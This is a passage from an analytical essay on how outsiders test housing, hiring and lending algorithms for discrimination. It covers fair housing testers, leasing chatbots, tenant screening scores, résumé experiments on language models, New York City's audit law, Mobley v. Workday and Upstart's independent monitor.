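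The administration then requested no money for the program in fiscal 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Al Green, 2026), but Congress funded it anyway. On July 2, 2026, HUD tried to change who receives the money. It had typically made more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000. It now planned to put $46 million of the $56 million for fiscal 2025 into five grants, including $25 million for one law school, according to *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups* (Raymond, 2026). For fiscal 2026, HUD excluded every group that had received a grant from the 2023 or 2024 money, according to the letter.

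Judge Myong Joun of the federal district court in Boston blocked the plan on August 26, finding that HUD had given no reasoned explanation for it. The groups can compete for grants again, but they have had to sue three times in two years to keep the program running. Groups that don't know whether they can pay their testers next year will find it hard to begin long investigations.

### Testers who don't want the apartment

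A test is more useful if the tester can take the result to court. In 1978 Sylvia Coleman, who is Black, repeatedly asked Havens Realty about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. Its employees told her that there were none, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, that there were some. Both testers worked for Housing Opportunities Made Equal, a fair housing group, and neither intended to rent.

The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held unanimously that being lied to about availability injured Coleman, even if she expected the lie and had no intention of renting. This injury gave her standing, the right to sue. Willis had no standing as a tester because he was told the truth. The group could sue if it proved its claim that Havens's conduct had impaired its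 counseling and referral services.

The Court has since become stricter about which injuries allow someone to sue. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could sue for damages over the false flag. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug, the Court held that an organization can't "spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate a defendant and campaign against it. The Court called *Havens* an unusual case but did not overrule it.

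Lower courts have since disagreed about what a fair housing group must show to have standing. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 19 local groups sued Deutsche Bank and Bank of America separately, alleging that each neglected foreclosed homes in communities of color. In March 2025 an Illinois judge let the groups seek damages from Deutsche Bank, because the neglect had made it harder for them to find homes for their clients. Four months later a Maryland judge ruled that they lacked standing to seek damages from Bank of America. In a third case, testers asked senior residences for sign-language interpreters for invented deaf relatives. Akinwumi reports that the Sixth Circuit sent that case back so that the plaintiff group could try to show interference with its "core business activities".

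A tester who is lied to about a vacancy still has clear standing to sue. A group whose only claimed injury is the money it spent on testing may not, so its standing is more secure if it also counsels tenants or helps them find homes.

### Messaging a leasing chatbot

Many recent tests concern housing vouchers, government subsidies that cover part of a low-income tenant's rent. Before chatbots, human agents often turned voucher holders away. In an Urban Institute pilot study for HUD, published in 2018, landlords refused vouchers in 78% of tests in Fort Worth and 15% in Washington, where the law forbids such refusals. Testing for voucher discrimination may not require paired testers. In Hawaii, testers for the Housing Rights Initiative telephoned Greystar, a large property manager, and one was told she couldn't count her voucher toward the income requirement. The group's representative told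 Honolulu Civil Beat that its complaint included only "very clear smoking gun instances."

A chatbot on a landlord's website now often answers the questions that testers used to ask by phone. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that testers can start conversations with a bot repeatedly and keep the transcripts, so they no longer have to rely on memory. To check for subtler differences in the bot's replies, a tester can send two messages that are identical except that one mentions a voucher.

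Repeating the test also helps account for randomness in a bot's responses. If a bot turns away voucher holders in all 30 test conversations, the tester can be about 95% confident that its refusal rate is at least 90%, since a bot with a 90% refusal rate would turn away all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

The best-known case began with a real applicant, Elizabeth Richardson, a Black voucher holder who wanted an apartment in Wheeling, Illinois. According to Open Communities (2024), the fair housing group she complained to, the leasing bot on the property manager Harbor Group's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher. Open Communities spent more than six months investigating over 100 Harbor Group properties and found the same blanket refusal in several states. In September 2023 it sued Harbor Group and PERQ, which supplied the bot.

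Federal law doesn't protect voucher holders as such, so the group argued disparate impact. Black people make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area, according to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023). The case settled in four months, before any court ruled on that argument. Harbor Group agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income and to accept two years of monitoring. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a bot that automatically denies housing to voucher applicants, as Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reports. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. PERQ's promise may matter more because the company can supply bots to many landlords.

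Testers also found that Tenant Turner's software for booking apartment tours let landlords set criteria that stopped voucher holders from scheduling a visit themselves, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026). The company removed the function and paid three fair housing groups $85,000. It denies that landlords used its platform to discriminate.

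Many states and cities forbid discrimination by source of income. There, a chat transcript showing a refusal to accept vouchers is direct evidence of a violation, and the tester doesn't need statistics about race. Voucher tests therefore depend less on the federal disparate-impact rules that HUD wants to remove.

A test of the software alone can miss discrimination by the people using it. Testers for New York's Fair Housing Justice Center contacted agents at Skyward Steel, a brokerage, about apartments in four buildings. The testers all received similar, apparently automatic replies saying that the firm waived its income and credit guidelines for voucher holders. The replies were unobjectionable, but the center's lawsuit accuses the firm of then ignoring voucher holders, according to the center's *Hiding Their Heads in the Sand* (2025). Testers found this only because they continued the conversation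 after the first message.

### *Louis v. SafeRent*

Next, when a tenant applies, the landlord may order a report from a tenant-screening company. Tenants often can't avoid these reports. In Washington, for example, RentGrow has had a contract since 2018 to screen tenants for landlords in the city's voucher program, according to a complaint published by EPIC (2024), a privacy organization.

Mary Louis, a Black security guard with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts, in 2021. She had years of good references from her previous landlord. SafeRent Solutions gave her a score of 324 and a recommendation to decline, and the management company rejected her. In May 2022, Louis, another tenant and a community organization sued SafeRent and the management company.

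The plaintiffs alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored vouchers, even though they cover most of the rent on average. They argued that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic voucher holders. They had no data on SafeRent's decisions, so their complaint used published statistics on credit scores by race. SafeRent replied that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it, because landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley rejected that defense and let the federal disparate-impact claim proceed.

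The parties settled in March 2024, and the court gave final approval that November. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but paid $2.275 million. It also agreed to restrict the use of its scores for voucher holders for five years, and to have an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs validate any new score for voucher holders.

Judge Kelley ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, goes further and tells landlords that the algorithm's unequal results were "sufficient" for liability under the Act, which no court decided. The plaintiffs got past the motion to dismiss with public statistics, and no judge or jury ever weighed evidence of how the score worked. Stewart uses the case as an example of a lawsuit that forced a company to hand over evidence about its algorithm, but the outcome supports a narrower point.

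### Why an outsider can't query the score

A tester can give a chatbot invented details, but a screening company uses the applicant's name, date of birth and often Social Security number to find her credit file and any eviction or criminal records. An invented applicant has no file to find. Testers can't legally use a real person's identity without permission either, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act makes it a crime to obtain someone's report under false pretenses. The Act also limits who may buy a report. A landlord may buy one on an applicant, but research interest alone doesn't entitle someone to buy one.

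Testers could volunteer their own files, but they couldn't change one detail and keep the rest the same. Two volunteers of different races will also differ in their debts, addresses and years of credit history.

A group with enough volunteers could compare approval rates instead. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants had passing scores, it would need about 170 volunteers of each race, according to the sample-size formula from the first section. That number is manageable, but the volunteers would have to resemble real applicants, and a landlord would have to agree to order 340 reports.

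Stewart's proposed interface would remove part of the problem, because the company would retrieve the applicant's file and let the applicant alter copies of it. Louis could have counted her voucher as income, or deleted a debt unrelated to rent, and seen whether her score crossed the cutoff. She would have learned why SafeRent rejected her, but not whether its score harmed Black applicants more than white ones.

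Testers today can check the criteria that landlords announce, but they cannot see the weights used to calculate a score. In Washington, the Equal Rights Center investigated a property manager whose websites said that it would disqualify people for past evictions and felony convictions. The center also found that the company required minimum credit scores from voucher holders, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *D.C. Civil Rights Group Settles Tenant Screening Discrimination Case*.

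### Does the law lack doctrine or information?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate-impact law fits algorithms better than the human decisions it was written for, and that plaintiffs lack only information. Many other scholars think new civil rights law is needed for algorithms.

Their first reason is consistency, which also makes software easier to test than people. Even a language model's varying answers form a pattern stable enough to measure. Algorithms are also replicable. Anyone with access can run the model on a population, split the results by race and test whether the difference is statistically significant. Unlike with a leasing agent, they can then remove an input that correlates with race, or retrain the model, and rerun it on the same population to measure how much the gap shrinks.

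The third property, which Kim and Eisler call flatness, means that a model is one uniform process, without a person's competing motives. This helps a plaintiff meet the requirement to identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, partly because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion. A single model used for every applicant is much easier to identify. Kim and Eisler therefore don't see opacity as an obstacle at this stage, because the plaintiff only has to show unequal outputs. They add that a company that can't explain its own model will struggle to show that the model is necessary.

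That last step is too optimistic, because a landlord could defend a score that nobody understands by showing that tenants with low scores more often failed to pay. The better reply to that defense, which also fits Louis's case, is that evidence from tenants without vouchers may not apply to voucher holders, because the government pays much of their rent.

Screening in practice also involves more than a model. SafeRent supplied the score, but a landlord made the final decision. At Skyward Steel, the alleged discrimination came after the automatic reply. In such cases the plaintiff has to work out whether the harm comes from the model, the cutoff or the people using them.

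Kim and Eisler's argument about information is stronger. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, searched legal databases and the web and found only 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination across all industries. The essay proposes three reforms.

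One proposal would extend tester standing to software, so that groups could submit synthetic applicants and sue over the results. Kim and Eisler say this requires no change to substantive law. That seems right for a chatbot that gives false information about a vacancy, because a human tester receives that information, as Coleman did. But if a synthetic applicant is rejected because of a score, nobody has lost a home and perhaps nobody has been told anything false, and *TransUnion* makes it doubtful that a court would find an injury. Synthetic applicants would also need credit files.

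Landlords, lenders and employers who use algorithms would have to report outcomes by protected group, much as large employers already report the makeup of their workforces. Such reports would have given Louis the figures she lacked. But landlords often don't record applicants' race, and Chien and colleagues list missing group data as one of the main problems in legal investigations. Estimating race from surnames and addresses introduces errors. Reports on applications would also omit people a chatbot turned away before they could apply, as happened at Harbor Group's properties.

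Regulators would also get a right to audit, with access to overall results but not to source code or trade secrets. Of the three reforms, this suits screening scores best, because the company can run its model on real files without showing them to outsiders, and overall results would do little to help anyone game the score. Its weakness is that it depends on a regulator willing to audit. In *NFHA Commends U.S. Senators for Demanding HUD Fund Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance accuses HUD of severely cutting its fair housing staff and refusing to act on complaints.

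States could use such a right sooner. The District of Columbia's attorney general and the Equal Rights Center have already settled with Entrata, a software company that ran a leasing call center. Entrata agreed to "hard code" voucher acceptance into its clients' policy documents wherever the law bans discrimination by source of income, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Resolution in Housing Voucher Discrimination Lawsuit*.

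Correcting a screening score would be legally harder than correcting a chatbot's answer about vouchers. Kim and Eisler concede Banks and colleagues' point that shrinking a racial gap may require considering race. More data would reveal such gaps, but legal doctrine would still leave unsettled what a company may do about them.

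## Hiring: résumé experiments and New York City's audit law

Researchers have tested employers with invented résumés for decades, and they now run the same experiments on language models. The software a particular employer uses to screen applicants is much harder to test, because only the employer sees the scores. New York City has tried to solve this by requiring employers to commission an audit and publish the results.

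### Résumés sent to employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, or about one in 10, and those with Black names 6.45% of the time, or about one in 15.

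For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of this gap.

Testing one company this way takes many applications. By the usual sample-size formula, distinguishing a 25% contact rate from a 23% rate requires roughly 7,100 applications per group. Kline and colleagues sent each company at most about 1,000 in total, which is enough to clearly detect only much larger gaps.

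Large companies also receive their applications through software, so an experiment like this tests the software and the recruiters together. If a company contacts Black applicants less often, the results don't show whether the software or the recruiters caused the difference.

### Résumés given to language models

Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. If an employer accepted every applicant above a certain score, these differences would change their chances by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

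Other experiments have found bias in different directions. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description. The models favored white names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked chat models whom to interview. Where they found bias, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

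The type of model may explain part of the conflict. A matching model mostly reflects which words tend to occur together in its training text. Developers also train chat models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, which might cause some of them to overcorrect.

An audit's result can also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate removed the bias when the prompt was bare. The bias returned when they added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%. An auditor who uses a bare prompt could therefore clear a model that would discriminate in practice.

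Scoring candidates one at a time can also give different results from choosing between them. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman, and the models picked the woman about 57% of the time. When the models rated résumés separately, the gap almost disappeared. They also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so a tester has to run every pair in both orders.

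Some employers may want a model only to summarize résumés for a recruiter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines whether the evaluative wording of such summaries changes with the applicant's name, using 320 first names from eight groups defined by race and sex. If the model describes one applicant as "solid" and an otherwise identical applicant with a different name as "outstanding", the wording could influence the recruiter even if the model never produces a score.

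Results for one job may not apply to another. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) uses Japanese names and compares a high-status and a low-status job in each of two industries, pairing finance manager with secretary and doctor with nurse. Each résumé appears under 12 male and 12 female names, which limits the effect of any single name's associations on the result.

A résumé can contain clues to an applicant's identity even when the name is hidden. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also adds awards and roles in organizations that hint at race or sex. These additions are realistic, but an award can look like an extra qualification, so the comparison résumé needs an equally impressive award.

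Differences in design make it hard to say whether models discriminate more or less than people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) makes the comparison easier by following the experiment of Kline and colleagues as closely as possible. It uses four matched Black-white pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. If a model accepted a quarter of the candidates, this sample could detect a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, roughly half the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers.

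### Why employers' own systems are harder to test

All of these experiments test general models. An employer's system may use the same model but remove names, add its own criteria or show recruiters only the 50 highest-scoring applicants. The experiments therefore don't show whether a particular employer's system is biased.

Workday's recruiting software, which many large companies use, has a feature called Candidate Skills Match that compares an application with the job posting. The employer sees a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The applicant sees only an invitation, a rejection or nothing. Workday says its customers can turn the feature off or ignore it, so two employers with the same software may treat the same résumé differently.

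Human review hides the score further, because when a recruiter reads the label and then rejects the applicant, an outsider can't tell how much the label mattered. Goodman points out in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* that someone usually looks at the applicants the software passes, but rarely at those it rejects. An instant rejection suggests that no person was involved, though it could come from a simple rule the employer wrote itself, such as requiring a license.

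A tester could try to buy the product and see the scores as a customer. But vendors sell these systems to companies under contracts that can restrict testing, and a new account wouldn't have another employer's settings. The tester could also apply for jobs under invented names, but this requires many accounts, usually breaks the site's terms and doesn't reveal the scores.

### Outside tests of commercial products

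Reporters have tested some products by posing as employers. For *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann posted a fake job on Curious Thing and MyInterview, two services that score recorded interviews. Schellmann then answered the questions by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English, and MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job.

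In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk ran a counterfactual test on Retorio, which estimates personality from video. They filmed an actress with and without glasses and with a headscarf, and edited a bookshelf into the background of a video. The personality scores changed, although none of these features indicates how well someone would do the job.

*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Le Chen and colleagues, 2018) examined how Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder ranked real people. The researchers searched for candidates as a recruiter would and collected results for about 855,000 people. Men ranked slightly higher than women with the same visible features. Since the researchers couldn't alter anyone's profile, a feature they couldn't see might explain part of the gap.

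Deeper tests have needed the vendor's help. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two such audits, including one of HireVue, which sells interview software. HireVue hired the auditing company ORCAA, which read the documentation for one assessment and interviewed staff and outside stakeholders, but didn't analyze HireVue's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required anyone who wanted to read the report to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

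Pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games, gave its source code and data to researchers at Northeastern University, including Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr*. The researchers examined seven models, some chosen at random, without telling the company in advance what they would check. They were paid before delivering the results and kept the right to publish, but they didn't disclose bias statistics for the final models.

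Both companies paid their auditors, but ORCAA, unlike the academics, depended on such contracts for its income. Brookings sees this as a likely reason for the difference in quality. Two audits are too few to prove that, but the incentive is clear, since companies can avoid hiring auditors who have found problems.

### How Local Law 144 works

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have any financial interest in the company other than the audit fee. Cen and Alur therefore classify the auditor as external rather than third-party.

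The audit's central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 180 of the men (30%) and 96 of the women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection procedure harms the group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied with the law but could still face a discrimination suit.

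If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss disparities near the top. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, 14% of the men and 6% of the women get an interview, which is a ratio of 0.43.

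Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. They may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the sample, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. If the most selected group had a 30% selection rate, advancing five people instead of four from a group of 20 applicants would raise that group's impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.83. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

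The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, sometimes pooled from several of the vendor's customers. A pooled ratio can hide a bad result at one employer. Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Goodman argues that such audits conflict with privacy because they work only if applicants disclose this information and let the employer keep it.

The employer must then post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. The summary doesn't include the tool's inputs, weights or cutoffs, so it would hardly help anyone game the tool. The employer must also give applicants at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

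### What compliance checks found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these disclosures on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because city rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and post nothing, and outsiders can't check that decision.

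For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people involved with the law. They concluded that it had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent. Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and vendors.

The city relies largely on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached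 the agency. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they are little threat to employers if violations go undetected.

### The paid audit and the direct test

Even if Local Law 144 were well enforced, its audits would measure something different from a counterfactual test. Suppose a tool takes five points off every woman's score, but the women who apply are better qualified. Men and women might pass at the same rate, giving an impact ratio of 1.00, but changing the sex on a few applications would reveal the penalty. The impact ratio can also reveal a disparate impact that a counterfactual test misses, for example when a trucking company requires a commercial license that fewer female applicants have.

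A paid auditor can also calculate the ratio for real applicants, which an outsider can't do without their records. But the auditor sees only the data and tools the company provides, while a tester with black-box access could choose inputs the company hadn't prepared for. Local Law 144 doesn't require it, but letting the auditor submit altered copies of real applications to the tool as the employer has configured it would combine the two methods and keep the scores private.

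### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and says that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023. He knew how often and how quickly the companies had rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. He could also quote Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", but he couldn't see his scores or find out which employers had turned on the AI features.

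A run of rejections is weak evidence by itself, because the chance of an offer varies enormously between jobs and applicants, and people who have had 100 rejections are the most likely to sue. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, fewer than one in 2,000 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer, but this calculation doesn't account for either factor.

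Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the disparate-impact claims proceed in 2024 but rejected the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age-discrimination suit. She treated the AI system as one policy that affected them all, much as Kim and Eisler would. Workday objected that the group would be too large, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020. Lin replied that the group's size was no reason to keep people from learning about the suit.

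Applicants could join the case only if they had applied to an employer that used the AI features, but Workday didn't want to reveal its customers. In the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), Judge Lin acknowledged that disclosing even a general customer list could harm the company. Under the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants therefore listed the employers they had applied to, and an outside administrator compared their answers with Workday's confidential list. This gave applicants access through an intermediary, but the administrator could only tell them whether they were eligible. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the software hadn't recommended them.

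Their lawyers were slow to look for that proof. They received a customer list in October 2025 but hadn't subpoenaed any employers by January 2026, according to the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Judge Lin questioned whether the lawyers could adequately represent potentially hundreds of millions of people.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on May 29, 2026, that Workday could withhold its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday didn't waive the privilege by saying publicly that it tests for bias. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests. A company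 that does so can advertise that it tests its product while keeping the results from the people it may have harmed.

Magistrate Judge Beeler also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contracts, the data belong to the customers (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). A year earlier, Judge Lin had thought a contract exception for court orders would probably allow access, but Beeler found that the exception gave Workday no right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs could still subpoena the employers, though some employers had told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's records on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

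Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday has failed to get an early appeal on the age claims. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn the suit into a class action that would also cover race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the plaintiffs. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison provides little evidence about discrimination, because people join the suit after failing to get jobs. A better test would compare how often the software gave good labels to older and younger applicants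 at the 112 employers.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, which was missing from the data they obtained. Judge Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute, but the plaintiffs would need applicants' records to do that. With Stewart's proposed interface, Mobley could have tested the effect of his own graduation year without those records, if the employer had used one of the features. The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027, more than four years after he sued.

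### Access rules in California, Colorado and Europe

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which helps preserve evidence for lawsuits. In June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that applicants may be able to sue Workday under California law because it allegedly designs and operates its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). From January 2027, state privacy rules will let applicants ask a covered business how it used automated technology in a decision about them. Neither the civil rights regulations nor the privacy rules let applicants submit test inputs.

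Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, entitled rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. Only the attorney general could demand an employer's assessments of the system. The legislature later postponed the law's start to June 2026.

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk but generally lets the vendor check its own compliance. Regulators can demand documentation and, in some cases, source code, and rejected applicants can ask for an explanation. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

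In a February 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law lets a person subject to an automated decision demand an explanation of how the company actually used her data. The court suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see, but either way she has to trust the company's own calculation.

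## Credit: Upstart, from an outside test to an independent monitor

Upstart, a California company, runs software that prices and approves personal loans for banks. A nonprofit tested the software through Upstart's public website, and a law firm later spent three years examining it with the company's data. Few other systems have gone through both kinds of audit.

### The outside test

Upstart's model has more than 1,500 variables, and in early 2020 one of them depended on where the applicant went to college. The Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns on student debt, suspected that this raised the price of loans for graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges.

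Its staff asked Upstart's website for quotes on a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt. As KPBS (2020) reported, they posed as a 24-year-old man in New York who worked as a financial analyst and earned $50,000 a year. They kept his savings and time in the job constant and changed only his college. Because Upstart's tool retrieves a credit report, every request used the same real person's report. Using a real report solved the problem that stops testers from querying tenant-screening scores.

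The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) published the quotes for three colleges:

| College | Annual rate, including fee | Origination fee | Total repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State (Hispanic-serving) | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard (historically Black) | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

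The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. He would also receive $729 less, because the fee comes out of the $30,000, so the total difference is about $4,200. With a three-year loan, he would repay only $583 more.

### Upstart's objections

Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart, summarized the company's objections in its first report. The Center had made 26 requests over two and a half months. Upstart said that changes to its model and to the person's credit report during that time caused about half of the price differences. The Center replied that any relevant change in the credit score fell outside the period of the published quotes.

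Even if Upstart was right, the other half of the Howard gap, about $1,750, remained. The Center could have avoided the dispute by requesting all the quotes on one day in random order, then repeating the first request to check that nothing had changed.

Upstart also pointed out that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. This is a stronger objection, because the Center published only three quotes. The Center said its findings were consistent across the colleges, but readers couldn't check whether historically Black colleges generally fared worse or NYU did unusually well.

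The company's last objection was that no two real applicants would match on 1,500 variables. That is true, but a counterfactual test doesn't require real applicants who match.

Five senators then asked Upstart how it used college data. It replied that its model sorted colleges into eight groups by their students' average admission test scores. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), who worked for the Center, used public scores to place 53 historically Black colleges in these groups and found only two in the top four. The disparity is smaller than that suggests, because the top four groups held only 355 of 2,903 colleges (12%), according to the table in the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. At that rate, six or seven of the 53 would have been there. Still, this is better evidence of a group effect than three quotes, because it concerns a rule that Upstart applied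 to every college.

Upstart defended the model by comparing it with traditional lending. Its representative said Howard students were 46% more likely to get a loan under its model and paid interest rates 18% lower, according to BMCC's *Borrowing costs depend on college status, study finds*. In their review, the senators objected that the company had compared its model with a hypothetical one it built itself, instead of comparing Black applicants with similar white applicants. Both could be right, since a model can lower prices for everyone and still charge one group more than another.

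### The terms of the monitorship

On December 1, 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million, and the firm's fee couldn't depend on its conclusions. The agreement also ruled out attorney-client privilege, which Workday later used to withhold its own bias tests.

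Upstart had to supply the data the monitor needed, but it could withhold source code and any details of its algorithms that the monitor didn't need for the tests. The monitor had the final say over its reports after hearing everyone's comments, but it couldn't publish Upstart's specific results on any test, so the public reports show which gaps crossed a threshold but not how large they were.

The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination during the agreement and not to disparage its "no-action letter". In this letter, first issued in 2017, the CFPB said it had no present intention of taking fair-lending action over the model. In return, Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. If it refused, the groups could end the agreement and sue over its lending, but they couldn't ask a court to enforce the recommendations.

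Relman Colfax worked with Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. They could analyze real applications, retrain Upstart's model with different variables and run the results through its pricing software. Relman Colfax later said that measures to protect confidential data had made this much slower than testing by a regulator or by Upstart itself.

Such measures can also make an audit less accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and health coverage. They found that removing or anonymizing parts of individual records could make estimates of the gaps between groups unreliable.

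### Estimating race

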